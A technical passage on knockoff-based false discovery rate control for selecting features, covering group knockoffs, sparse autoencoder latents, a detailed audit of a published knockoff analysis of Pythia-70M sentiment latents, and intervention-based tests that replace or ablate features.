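When two features are near-duplicates, small recording errors can change which one is the true feature. Suppose that insults ($X_1$) and exclamation marks ($X_2$) have a correlation of 0.99, and that hostility depends only on insults. The analyst records insults with an independent error of variance 0.02. The recorded insults and the exclamation marks then both have a correlation of 0.99 with the actual insults. They measure the actual insults equally well, so a regression gives each a coefficient of about 0.5. If the error variance is 0.1, the coefficients are 0.17 for the recorded insults and 0.83 for the exclamation marks.

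Exclamation marks are non-null in both cases because they carry information about hostility that the recorded insults lack. As with unmeasured causes, selecting them is correct but does not show that they cause hostility.

Leaving a feature out is the extreme case of recording it badly. When insults are left off the list, exclamation marks get a coefficient of 0.99. Bhaduri and colleagues describe the same danger in the common practice of dropping one feature when the features have a constant sum. In their example, only one microbe affects the risk of bowel cancer. The answer stays right unless that microbe is the one dropped, in which case all the others become non-null.

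Geneticists often face this problem because most studies measure only a fraction of the variants in the genome. Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues (2020) explain in *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome* why filling in the missing variants with a statistical model does not help. The filled-in values are computed from the measured variants, so they add no information about the trait and are null by construction. Without strong assumptions, nobody can tell whether the causal variant is the missing one or one of those used to fill it in.

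### Testing groups of features

If the data cannot separate $X_1$ from $X_2$, the analyst can test them together. For a group $G$ of features, the null hypothesis becomes

$$Y\perp X_G\mid X_{-G},$$

where $X_{-G}$ stands for all the features outside the group. A pair of exact duplicates is non-null as a group, although each member is null on its own. For near-duplicates, the evidence that at least one of the pair matters is as strong at a correlation of 0.999 as at zero, so about a thousand observations are enough where separating the two would take 450,000.

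Dai and Barber extended fixed-X knockoffs to groups, and later work did the same for model-X knockoffs. *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (Chu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) states that exchanging whole groups with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are in the same group, they are always exchanged together, so the knockoff of $X_1$ no longer has to correlate with $X_2$ as $X_1$ does. In the Gaussian recipe, the matrix $S$ can therefore have non-zero entries between members of the same group.

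Grouping makes a large difference for the two features with a correlation of 0.8. When they were tested individually, each knockoff had to have a correlation of at least 0.6 with its original. If the two features form a group and no others are correlated with them, the analyst can set $S=\Sigma$, which makes the knockoff pair independent of the original pair. If other groups are correlated with this one, $S$ has to be smaller. *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (Dai and Barber, 2016) builds $S$ by multiplying each group's covariance matrix by the same number $\gamma$, which is as close to 1 as the other correlations allow.

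The analyst then gives each group a single statistic, such as

$$W_G=\sum_{j\in G}|\hat b_j|-\sum_{j\in G}|\hat b_{j+p}|,$$

and applies the knockoff+ threshold to the groups. The signs of the null groups are fair coin flips, so the earlier proof carries over, and the expected share of null groups among the selected ones is at most $q$.

Dai and Barber simulated 3,000 observations of 1,000 features in 200 groups of five, with 20 groups affecting the response. As the correlation within groups rose from 0 to 0.9, ordinary knockoffs rapidly lost power, while group knockoffs lost little. Both controlled the share of false groups at the target of 0.2. The simulation favoured group knockoffs, because the groups matched the true structure exactly and every member of an important group had an effect. The ordinary knockoffs used the standard $S$ and the true coefficients had random signs, so the reconstruction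 effect probably accounts for part of their loss of power.

Chu and colleagues ran a harder test, forming the groups from the data and choosing 50 important features at random from 1,000. All the constructions they tried controlled the group FDR at 10%. Dai and Barber's simple choice of $S$ generally had the least power, and the maximum entropy and minimum reconstructability criteria, adapted to groups, had the most.

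Testing groups still requires knowing the feature distribution, because a knockoff group must reproduce the joint distribution of its own members and their dependence on all the other groups. The constructions of Chu and colleagues match only means and covariances. This worked in their simulations with real genetic variants, but it has the weaknesses already described for latents.

Another option is to keep one representative of each group, called a prototype, and run the ordinary filter on the prototypes. Chen, Hou and Hou (2017), in *Some Analysis of the Knockoff Filter and its Variants*, derive the prototypes from principal components, which are weighted sums of a group's features chosen to have the most variance, and prove exact control of the group FDR. When the prototypes are single features instead, the null hypothesis conditions only on the other prototypes, so a prototype can be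 non-null because of a discarded feature in another group.

### Forming the groups

The analyst has to fix the groups without looking at the response. Any grouping chosen this way keeps the FDR guarantee, and a poor one only reduces power or clarity. Chu and colleagues use hierarchical clustering, which starts with single features and keeps merging the most similar groups until the average correlation between any two groups falls below a cut-off of 0.5. For latents, the analyst can compute the correlations on unlabelled texts.

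Clustering by pairwise correlation misses dependence that is spread over many features. If every text activates exactly one of a thousand latents, the pairwise correlations are close to zero, so the clustering would leave each latent in its own group. Every group would then be null, because the other groups determine whether its latent is active. Checking how well the other groups predict each group, before using the labels, would reveal the problem.

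Selecting single features and grouping them afterwards does not control the group FDR. Suppose an analysis selects ten latents, nine of them true discoveries from one group and one a false discovery from another. Only 10% of the selected latents are false discoveries, but 50% of the selected groups are. Candès and colleagues warn that this mismatch can make a genetic analysis completely misleading if researchers select variants but interpret them as regions.

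### Choosing the resolution

Large groups are easier to detect, but selecting one is less informative. It indicates that the group carries information about the label that the other groups lack, but not which members are responsible or how many. A single group containing all 512 latents would be non-null whenever the latents carried any information about the label.

Sesia and colleagues divided the genome into contiguous groups at seven resolutions, with narrower groups at each successive one. They ran the filter separately at each resolution on about 591,000 variants from 350,000 people, with a target false discovery rate of 0.1. The table gives the number of groups selected for three traits.

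| Average width of a group, in thousands of DNA letters | Height | Platelet count | Cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 226 | 3,284 | 1,460 | 514 |
| 88 | 1,976 | 890 | 182 |
| 42 | 823 | 408 | 51 |
| 18 | 388 | 276 | 0 |
| 4 | 336 | 161 | 0 |
| 1 | 170 | 181 | 0 |
| Single variants | 173 | 143 | 0 |

The guarantee applies to each row separately. No theorem extends it to a combined list that reports the narrowest finding at each place in the genome, though the false discovery rate of such lists stayed close to the target in simulations. The separate lists can also contradict each other by selecting a narrow group but not the wider group that contains it. Sesia and colleagues offer a version that prevents this but has somewhat less power. An analyst who wants a single list with a guarantee should choose the resolution before seeing the results.

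Coarse groups also help when a causal feature is missing, because a measured feature that stands in for it is likely to be in the same group. *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) gives this as a reason to expect coarser groups to be more robust. However, a test of a larger group conditions on fewer features, so it controls for less confounding.

The minimum of $1/q$ selections now applies to groups. Suppose 15 latents matter and clustering puts them in five groups. At $q=0.1$, a filter on single latents could select all 15, but a filter on groups must select at least ten groups to select any, so it will usually return an empty list. Sesia and colleagues suggest that this minimum may explain why they found no regions for glaucoma at any resolution, while a conventional analysis found five.

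### Latents that split, absorb and mix concepts

Autoencoders produce several kinds of closely related latents. One kind comes from feature splitting, where a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the larger dictionary also keeps a general punctuation latent that is active exactly when one of the three is, a label that depends on punctuation has two Markov blankets, the general latent alone and the three specific ones together, so all four latents are null. Real latents rarely match this exactly, so the practical problem is near-duplicates.

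In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a latent for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because another latent detects that name. Absorption can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "Lily" adds two perpendicular directions of length 1 to the activations, one for female names and one for that specific name. Two latents, each active at strength 1, incur a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

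Absorption acts like a recording error in the general latent. If a label depends only on whether a text contains a female name, the "Lily" latent is non-null because it is active in cases that the general latent misses. An analyst could easily and mistakenly conclude that the name Lily has a special connection with the label.

Narrower dictionaries show less absorption but more feature hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) identified in *Feature Hedging*. When a dictionary has too few latents for all the concepts, a latent for one concept also includes part of a correlated concept that has no latent, because this lowers the reconstruction error. In a toy example with one latent and two concepts, where the second concept occurred only together with the first, the latent's alignment with the second was about a quarter of its alignment with the first. When the concepts were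 negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second concept instead.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing training. They recorded how far the existing decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. They tried widths from 128 to 65,536 on Gemma-2-2b, a small open model. Hedging fell sharply as the width increased, but some remained in every autoencoder. An analyst therefore cannot avoid both problems by changing the width.

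Grouping can deal with splitting and absorption if the related latents end up in the same group, but clustering by the correlation between their activations may not put them there. Suppose a general concept occurs in 25% of texts and a specific one in a fifth of those. With complete absorption, the general latent is active on 20% of texts and the specific one on 5%, never together. Their correlation is −0.11, so a cut-off of 0.5 would put them in separate groups. But their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, because the specific latent's direction includes the general one. Clustering by decoder direction as well as by correlation should therefore group more of these pairs, and neither measure uses the labels.

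Grouping latents cannot recover a concept that no latent represents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that latents are likely to miss complex behaviour such as reasoning, which takes many forms but often comes with a few fixed cues, such as the word "wait". They prove in a simplified model that a sparsity penalty suppresses the varied part much more than the cue. In 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they then selected the latents whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. Inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of these latents.

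Ma and colleagues chose their latents by marginal differences, so we can't tell from their figures how often knockoffs would select such cues. But if the dictionary has no latent for reasoning itself, a latent for "wait" can be non-null given every other latent, and an analyst using perfect knockoffs would select it. Inserting the word into ordinary text, as Ma and colleagues did, is an easy way to find out what a selected latent responds to before naming it after the label.

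## A worked audit: knockoffs on the sparse autoencoder features of Pythia-70M

Most of the difficulties described so far arise in a published analysis of the small language model Pythia-70M. In November 2025, Enkhbayar used model-X knockoffs to find which of the model's latents are related to whether a film review is favourable, and presented this as the first use of the method to interpret a network's internals. The paper gives enough detail to check most of the steps.

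### Design and result

The data are 4,096 texts from SST-2, a collection of film-review excerpts that people have labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar recorded the model's activations at layer 3, passed them through an existing autoencoder with 32,768 latents, and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. The paper does not specify whether each latent's single value for a text is its activation at the last word, an average over all the words, or something else.

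Enkhbayar built the knockoffs with the Gaussian recipe, estimating the covariances from the same 4,096 texts, adding 0.002 to each variance for numerical stability, and using a single value of $s$ for all the latents. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty assigned a coefficient to each of the 1,024 columns, and each latent's $W$ is its absolute coefficient minus that of its knockoff. At $q=0.1$, the knockoff+ threshold was 0.158 and the filter selected 129 latents.

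Several of these choices are sound. Using a human label as the response allows the null hypothesis to be true for many latents, which would be unlikely if the response were an exact function of them. Knockoff+ is the right threshold for a claim about the FDR. The code is public and the random seed is fixed, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

The regression formula in the paper, however, cannot have produced the reported scores. It minimises

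$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(\beta_0+x_i^\top\beta)}\big)+\frac1C\|\beta\|_1$$

with $C=1$. At the minimum, a column has a non-zero coefficient only if the average product of its values and the prediction errors has size 1. Every prediction error is smaller than 1, so this average cannot exceed the latent's mean activation. For latent 8905, which has the highest score, the mean activation is 0.195. Its coefficient should therefore be zero, but a score of 1.553 requires a coefficient at least that large.

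Standard software applies $C$ to the sum of the losses instead of their average, which makes the penalty 4,096 times weaker. Enkhbayar probably ran that version. With a penalty this weak, nearly every column gets a non-zero coefficient, and the scores behave much like differences between ordinary logistic regression coefficients.

### Where the threshold comes from

The paper does not list all 512 scores, but the knockoff+ rule reveals how many are strongly negative. Let $N_-$ be the number of latents with $W\le-0.158$. The rule requires

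$$\frac{1+N_-}{129}\le0.1,$$

so $N_-$ is at most 11. It must in fact be exactly 11, unless there are ties. If the next latent below the threshold in absolute value had a positive score, including it would have lowered the estimate, and the filter would have done so. The next score is therefore negative, and counting it must push the estimate above 0.1. This means that $(2+N_-)/129$ exceeds 0.1, which rules out any value of $N_-$ below 11.

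The estimated false discovery proportion is $12/129$, or 9.3%. Even with perfect knockoffs, the actual proportion could differ a good deal. If all 11 strongly negative latents are null, and we ignore that the threshold was chosen using the data, the number of null latents among the 129 is distributed like the number of heads before the twelfth tail in a series of fair coin flips. That number averages 12, with a standard deviation of about 5, and has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of being 21 or more, which would be at least 16% of the list.

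Enkhbayar also concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information relevant to sentiment and 75% do not. The 25% is the share that the filter selected. It doesn't follow that the other 75% carry no such information, because the filter limits false selections but not omissions. An unselected latent may have an effect too weak to detect.

The reported scores suggest a different split. Of the 512 scores, 332 are positive and 180 are negative or zero. If null latents are equally likely to score above or below zero, at most about 360 latents are null, so at least about 152, or 30%, should be non-null. This calculation assumes that the knockoffs are valid, as does the 25% figure.

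### Information about the label, given 511 other latents

The response variable in this analysis is the human label for each review, and Pythia-70M supplied only the activations. Selecting a latent therefore means that it helps predict the human label when the other latents in the analysis are known. Enkhbayar often goes further and describes the selected latents as genuine computational features. The limitations section, however, concedes that a statistical association does not establish causal importance, and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

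*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) cites this study as an example of work that controls selection errors without testing the effect of an intervention. The paper proves that scores calculated from observed activations and responses cannot, in general, determine the effect of changing a latent. Two models can give the same output for every activation vector in the data but different outputs when a researcher shifts the activations in a direction in which the data never vary.

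Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents by an importance score that accounts for dependence among them. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The score was not a knockoff statistic, but it measured association with the model's own output, which is closer to what the model computes than a human label is.

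The reduction from 32,768 latents to 512 does not use the labels, so it does not favour latents that fit them by chance, and the knockoff guarantee can still hold. However, the reduction changes the null hypothesis. A latent is now null if it is independent of the label given the other 511 latents in the analysis, without conditioning on the 32,256 that were dropped.

A latent can therefore be non-null simply because it stands in for one that was left out, such as a latent for the word "masterpiece" that is active too rarely to be among the 512. Enkhbayar acknowledges that ranking by activity may miss rare but important latents. Leaving those latents out can also add others to the list.

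### Copies that are never zero

The filter's third-ranked latent, number 26371, is active on 5.2% of the texts. Its column therefore contains about 213 positive numbers and 3,883 exact zeros. A Gaussian knockoff is never exactly zero, so anyone comparing the two columns could tell which was the original. Two of the ten highest-ranked latents are this sparse, although the text of the paper describes all ten as active on at least 26% of inputs.

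The divergence is infinite for latents like these, so the bound of Barber and colleagues gives no protection. They noted that their theory could be extended to variables that are partly discrete and partly continuous, as latents are. Such an extension would not help here, because latent 26371 has a 94.8% chance of being exactly zero and its knockoff has no chance of it.

How much the columns otherwise differ depends on $s$. At one extreme, the latent is unrelated to the other 511 and $s$ equals its variance, so its knockoff is a fresh Gaussian draw. Latent 26371 has a mean of 0.161 overall and 3.1 when active. If it always took the value 3.1 when active, its standard deviation would be 0.69. A Gaussian column with the same mean and standard deviation is negative on 41% of texts, which is impossible for a latent, and reaches 3.1 on about one text in 100,000. At the other extreme, $s$ is close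 to zero and the knockoff is the original column plus a little noise, so it keeps the bursts of activity but replaces the exact zeros with small positive and negative numbers.

Enkhbayar correctly states in the abstract that the guarantee holds under the usual model-X assumptions and that the analysis replaces the distribution of the latents with a Gaussian one. In the introduction, however, Enkhbayar wrongly claims finite-sample control for any distribution. These latents do not meet the conditions for even the guarantee stated in the abstract.

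### Whether matching two moments is enough here

An infinite divergence doesn't prove that the FDR was too high. The best defence of the analysis is Fan and colleagues' theorem on Gaussian knockoffs that match two moments. The analysis easily meets one of the theorem's conditions, since least squares needs more observations than columns and there are four times as many texts as columns.

But the theorem does not cover this statistic. Its results for regression coefficients assume a linear model for the response, which does not fit a binary label. The theorem also requires the joint covariance matrix of features and knockoffs to be far from singular. Enkhbayar set $s$ to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix, capped at 0.95. Unless the cap applied, this choice makes the joint covariance matrix of the working distribution exactly singular.

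The use of logistic regression matters because it gives a text with predicted probability $p$ a weight of $p(1-p)$, so texts that the regression predicts confidently count for little. Suppose that a null latent is active only on emphatic reviews, whether positive or negative, and is uncorrelated with every other latent. If the regression predicts these reviews with 95% confidence, each has a weight of $0.95\times0.05=0.0475$.

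The Gaussian knockoff of this latent is noise that varies equally over all the texts, and their average weight might be 0.15. The random error in the latent's coefficient is then larger than the error in its knockoff's by a factor of

$$\sqrt{0.15/0.0475}\approx1.8.$$

As a result, the latent outscores its knockoff about 67% of the time instead of 50%, even though every mean and covariance is exactly right. The imbalance is greater among large scores, which determine what the filter selects. A proper knockoff would also be active only on emphatic reviews, so its coefficient would have the same error. This problem would not occur in a linear regression with constant noise, because all the texts would have equal weight.

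Results on other data are mixed. Gaussian knockoffs did well with the binary HIV mutations but failed when Romano and colleagues simulated features that were mostly zero, though that simulation had far fewer observations per column than the Pythia analysis. The true FDR of the procedure used on Pythia-70M could therefore be near 10% or well above it, and the reported results don't show which.

### The unreported size of s

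The paper gives neither $s$ nor the smallest eigenvalue, so readers cannot tell how closely the knockoffs resemble the latents. Barber and Candès's original recipe applies to columns scaled to the same length. Enkhbayar centred the columns but did not scale them, so a latent with variance $v$ has a correlation of $1-s/v$ with its knockoff, not $1-s$.

With unscaled columns, the least variable latent limits $s$ for every latent. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the smallest variance, so $s$ is at most twice that variance. The latents differ greatly in scale, with mean activations ranging from 0.098 to 1.683 among the top ten alone. If one latent had a variance of 0.01, $s$ would be at most 0.02, and a latent with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its knockoff.

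Having only eight texts per latent also adds error to the estimated covariance matrix. If 512 independent features all had variance 1, the smallest eigenvalue of their true covariance matrix would be 1, but the estimate from 4,096 observations would be about 0.42. This kind of error makes $s$ too small, which reduces power but is otherwise fairly safe.

Adding 0.002 to the variances guarantees only that $s$ is at least 0.004. At that value, the correlation between latent 26371 and its knockoff would exceed 0.99. An unpenalised logistic regression on 4,096 texts would estimate the difference between a latent's coefficient and its knockoff's with a standard error of about 0.9, and only eight of the 512 latents score higher than that. With knockoffs this close to the originals, a filter would normally select very few latents, so the 129 selections suggest either that $s$ was much larger or that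 the scores reflect some flaw in the knockoffs. A reader needs the value of $s$ to judge which is more likely.

Gaussian knockoffs of latents may have low power. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera reports that these knockoffs selected none of 89 latents in GPT-2 small, where tests based on ablation found six.

### One draw, and texts that overlap

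All the reported results come from one set of knockoffs drawn with one random seed. Another seed would give a different list, and the paper doesn't show whether the two lists would share 120 latents or 70. The latents just above the threshold of 0.158 are the most likely to change. Half the selected scores could easily lie close to it, because the average is only 0.363 and the top ten contribute almost a quarter of the total.

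The texts may also cause a problem, because the recipe draws the knockoffs for each text separately, as if the texts were independent. Enkhbayar took the sample from the training split of SST-2, which consists mostly of phrases cut from a smaller number of sentences. A sample of 4,096 can therefore include both a sentence and a clause from it, with nearly the same words and usually the same label.

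As an extreme case, suppose that every text appears twice, and take a null latent that is unrelated to all the others. The latent and the label each have the same value in both copies of a text, so any chance agreement between them counts twice. The knockoff has fresh noise in each copy, so its chance agreements with the label partly cancel. The error in the latent's coefficient is then $\sqrt2$ times as large as the error in its knockoff's, and the latent outscores its knockoff 61% of the time. A random sample would have much less overlap, but any overlap favours the originals and so tends to raise the FDR.

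### Evidence that selection produces by itself

Enkhbayar offers three figures as confirmation that the selected latents are real. The mean score of the selected latents is 5.40 times the mean absolute score of the others. Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by a typical standard deviation, is 1.79. A logistic regression reaches a training accuracy of 77.4%.

The first two figures compare the scores of groups that were formed using those same scores, so a gap between high-scoring and low-scoring latents is inevitable. Drawing scores from a normal distribution centred at zero and calling the top quarter "selected" shows how large the gap would be without any signal. For training accuracy, the comparison is an ordinary linear regression of 4,096 coin-flip labels on columns of random numbers.

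| Figure | Reported | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean selected score divided by mean absolute rejected score | 5.40 | 2.0 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 1.79 | 2.7 |
| Training accuracy with 1,024 columns | 77.4% | 72% |
| Training accuracy with 129 columns | 77.4% | 57% |

Cohen's $d$ cannot be evidence of signal, because it is higher for noise than for the real scores. A few very large real scores lower it by increasing the spread within the selected group. The ratio of 5.40 exceeds the value for noise because the real scores have a long positive tail but no long negative tail. But the filter had already used this asymmetry when it compared 129 high scores with 11 low ones. If bad knockoffs had caused the asymmetry, the ratio would be just as high.

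The table lists the training accuracy twice because the paper attributes it to two different models. A figure caption gives 77.4% for a regression on the 129 selected latents, while the main text gives it for the regression on all the latents and their knockoffs, which has 1,024 columns. For the larger regression, 77.4% is not far above the training accuracy of a regression on random numbers. For the smaller one, it would be much better evidence that the selected latents carry information about sentiment, though the labels had already been used to choose them. Accuracy on new reviews would not be inflated by the number of columns or by the selection.

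### Latents with negative scores

The five lowest-scoring latents have scores from −0.297 to −0.445. Enkhbayar interprets these latents as misleading, suggesting that they correlate with sentiment in this data set but are not genuine mechanisms, and that the knockoffs did better because they break causal links.

Chance is a much simpler explanation, since half of all null latents should score lower than their knockoffs. A negative score does not show that a latent correlates with sentiment, and the paper does not report the correlations of these five latents. A knockoff also does not break causal links, because it is only a column of numbers that the analyst generates without using the labels.

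A latent that matters can even have a large negative score, because this choice of $s$ sometimes lets a regression reconstruct a true effect from the knockoffs. Drawing new knockoffs would help distinguish the explanations. A null latent with valid knockoffs should have a positive score in about half of the draws, while a latent with a reconstructed effect would tend to stay negative.

### Repairing the analysis

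The analyst should first repair the data by using whole reviews that do not overlap, and by choosing the 512 latents and estimating the feature distribution on other texts. Neither task needs labels, so a million texts would be feasible. The analyst should also scale the columns to the same variance before choosing $S$, preferably choosing it by minimising reconstructability or maximising entropy instead of using one value for every latent. The report should include each latent's correlation with its knockoff.

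The knockoffs should be zero as often as the latents. *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) deals with a similar problem in counts of gut microbes and of molecules in single cells, which also contain many zeros. It gives each feature its own distribution with extra probability at zero and links the features through a Gaussian copula, which treats each one as a transformed hidden Gaussian variable.

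For latent 26371, the hidden variable would be standard normal, and the latent would be active only when that variable exceeded 1.63, which happens 5.2% of the time. The analyst would draw hidden values that fit the observed latents, make Gaussian knockoffs of those values, and transform the knockoffs back into latent activations. The knockoff would be zero on 94.8% of texts, like the original. The analyst must draw the hidden values for all the latents in a text from their joint distribution, because drawing them separately would lose the correlations among latents that are zero together.

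A Gaussian copula still allows only one kind of dependence. It would reproduce a tendency for two latents to be active together, but not a rule that exactly one of a large group is active in every text. An analyst should therefore test the new knockoffs by swapping random sets of latents with their knockoffs, on texts not used to fit the copula.

The most informative repair is to simulate labels on the real latents, because this measures the error rate of this combination of knockoffs and logistic regression. Some of the simulated effects should depend on emphasis or products of latents. If the average false discovery proportion stays near 10%, the missing zeros probably did little harm. Also giving effects to a few of the 32,256 omitted latents would show how many of the 512 the filter selects as stand-ins for them.

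Shuffling the real labels is an easier but much weaker test. It makes every latent null, so knockoff+ should select something in no more than about a tenth of the runs. But null latents are most likely to cause false discoveries when they are correlated with latents that matter, and shuffling leaves none that do.

For the real labels, the analyst should fix the official draw of knockoffs in advance and report how often each latent is selected in, say, 50 further draws. Near-duplicate latents should be analyzed as groups. To check that the selected latents carry information about sentiment, the analyst can fit a classifier to them and compare its accuracy on new reviews with that of classifiers that use all 512 latents or 129 chosen at random.

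To show that Pythia-70M uses these latents, an analyst needs a different experiment. The analyst would have to get a rating of each review from the model, for example from the probabilities it gives to "good" and "bad" as the next word, then change the latents and see whether the rating changes.

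## Testing the trained model directly by replacing or ablating features

An analyst who can run the model can test whether it uses a feature by changing that feature, running the model again and comparing the outputs, instead of inferring this from observational data. Several procedures use such comparisons to select features while controlling the false discovery rate (FDR). None of them requires knowing the joint distribution of the features, but each relies on other assumptions, some of which are also hard to meet.

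### Redrawing a feature many times

Burns and colleagues compare a feature's value on one input with draws from a chosen distribution $Q$. In their randomisation test, the analyst first computes a statistic $t$ from the model's output on the actual input, such as the predicted probability of a class. The analyst then draws $K$ replacement values for the feature from $Q$, given the other features, and runs the model on each altered input to get $\tilde t^{(1)},\dots,\tilde t^{(K)}$. The p-value is

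$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{k:\tilde t^{(k)}\ge t\}}{K+1}.$$

If the null is true, $t$ is another draw from the same distribution as the others, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$ values. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/101$, or about 0.0099.

The analyst repeats this for all $N$ features and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $iq/N$ and selects the features with the $i$ smallest p-values. To be able to select even one of 512 features at $q=0.1$, the analyst needs at least 5,119 draws per feature, or about 2.6 million model runs for a single input.

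The procedure controls the FDR if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. Under other kinds of dependence, the FDR can exceed the target by a factor of up to about the logarithm of the number of tests, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). A more conservative correction controls the FDR under any dependence, but Burns and colleagues found it unnecessary in their simulations.

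### Drawing once per feature

Thousands of runs per feature are too many for a large network, so Burns and colleagues also devised a one-shot test. The analyst draws one replacement for each feature and computes the difference

$$z_j=T(f(x))-T(f(\tilde x^{(j)})),$$

where $\tilde x^{(j)}$ is the input with only feature $j$ replaced, and $T$ turns the output into the statistic. For a null feature, the actual value and the replacement come from the same distribution, so $z_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The analyst can therefore apply the knockoff+ threshold to these differences. To detect effects in either direction, the analyst draws a second replacement and measures how far each output is from the output for that one.

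The proof of FDR control requires the $z_j$ to be independent. They are independent if the features are independent and the model adds up their separate effects, because each difference then depends on only one feature. If features interact, the differences are dependent even when the features are independent.

For $M$ independent inputs with up to $N$ features each, Burns and colleagues prove a weaker bound of $Nq$. They applied the one-shot test to BERT on 1,000 film reviews with 95,518 word pieces in total, at a target of 0.15. The bound exceeds 1 once a review has seven word pieces, so it gave no useful limit for this analysis. Testing one randomly chosen word per review would have kept the bound at 0.15 but covered far fewer words.

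The simulation results are more encouraging. One model was the network that sums the absolute values of 25 features. The other had 100 features in 50 pairs and added a weight to the output whenever both features in a pair exceeded 3 in absolute value. The table gives the results at a target of 0.2.

| Features | Model | Randomisation test, FDR | Randomisation test, power | One-shot test, FDR | One-shot test, power |
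|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Network | 0.139 | 0.979 | 0.212 | 0.962 |
| Correlated | Network | 0.129 | 0.716 | 0.142 | 0.611 |
| Independent | Pairs | 0.002 | 0.393 | 0.006 | 0.836 |
| Correlated | Pairs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.025 |

Both tests nearly always kept the FDR within the target. But when the features were correlated, they made almost no discoveries with the model of pairs. In that simulation, $Q$ was centred on a weighted sum of the earlier features, which was often far from zero. Many replacements therefore probably also exceeded 3, which would leave the output unchanged.

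### Why the sampler still matters

The analyst still needs a way to draw one feature given the others. This is easier than making knockoffs, because the replacements for different features do not have to be consistent with each other. For the film reviews, Burns and colleagues trained a second copy of BERT to fill in missing words, and for photographs they used a network that fills in missing regions.

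The randomisation test's p-values remain valid even with a poor sampler, because the null hypothesis refers to whatever $Q$ the analyst used. But a poor sampler can make a correct rejection meaningless. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship reduced the predicted probability of "airship" from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing a patch of empty sky also reduced it, to 0.811, and the one-shot test selected the patch. Burns and colleagues traced this to an unrealistic fill. The model did respond to the change, but that doesn't show that it uses that patch of sky to recognise airships.

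This kind of error is often visible, unlike the errors in a set of knockoffs, because an analyst can look at the altered photograph or read the altered sentence. But an analyst has no similar way to judge whether an altered list of latents is realistic.

### Replacing a feature with a constant

The simplest replacement is a fixed number, which needs no sampler. Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, use constants to test the same null hypothesis as knockoffs. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor of the label and $L$ a loss such as squared error. The importance of feature $j$ is the increase in expected loss when a constant $c$ replaces it:

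$$\psi_j=\mathbb E\,L\big(Y,f^*(c,X_{-j})\big)-\mathbb E\,L\big(Y,f^*(X)\big).$$

If the feature is null, $f^*$ doesn't depend on it and $\psi_j=0$.

The analyst trains a predictor on part of the data and estimates both losses on the rest. If the analyst used the same observations for both, a perfect predictor would give identical losses for a null feature. With an imperfect predictor, the losses would differ only because of fitting errors, and the signs of those differences would not be fair coin flips. Wen and colleagues therefore estimate the two losses on separate halves of the held-out data, so that a null feature's score is mostly sampling noise and about equally likely to be positive or negative.

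If every feature used the same two halves, the null features would all have nearly the same score, so either all or none of their scores would be positive. A new random split for each feature removes most of this dependence. Wen and colleagues then multiply each score by the estimated loss after replacement, which tends to be larger for important features, and apply the plain knockoff threshold.

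The FDR is provably at most $q$ in the limit as the sample grows, provided that the number of strong features also grows without limit and the predictor's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 at 10,000 observations. The analyst therefore has to estimate the relation between features and label well, instead of the distribution of the features. When only a few features matter, the relation is often easier to estimate than the distribution.

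The simulations show the same trade-off. Wen and colleagues compared their method with Gaussian knockoffs on 300 features, using a linear response, a lasso and a target FDR of 0.2. With 400 observations and 5% of the features important, their method with its recommended constant had an FDR of 0.203 and a power of 94%, compared with 0.025 and 27% for knockoffs. With 700 observations and 20% of the features important, knockoffs did better, with a power of 86% against 40%. On a nonlinear response with heavy-tailed, correlated features, the FDR of knockoffs rose to 0.295, while that of their method stayed at 0.204 when its predictor combined several learning algorithms.

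### Constants and correlated features

Wen and colleagues point out an apparent advantage of replacing a feature with a constant $c$ when features are correlated. In a linear model with two features of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, leaving out a feature with coefficient $b$ and refitting raises the squared error by $b^2(1-\rho^2)$, which approaches 0 as $\rho$ approaches 1. Replacing the feature with $c$ without refitting raises the error by $b^2(1+c^2)$, whatever the correlation. A larger constant gives a stronger signal but also magnifies errors in the fitted predictor. Wen and colleagues recommend $c=1.645$ for standardised features, which makes the increase $3.7b^2$.

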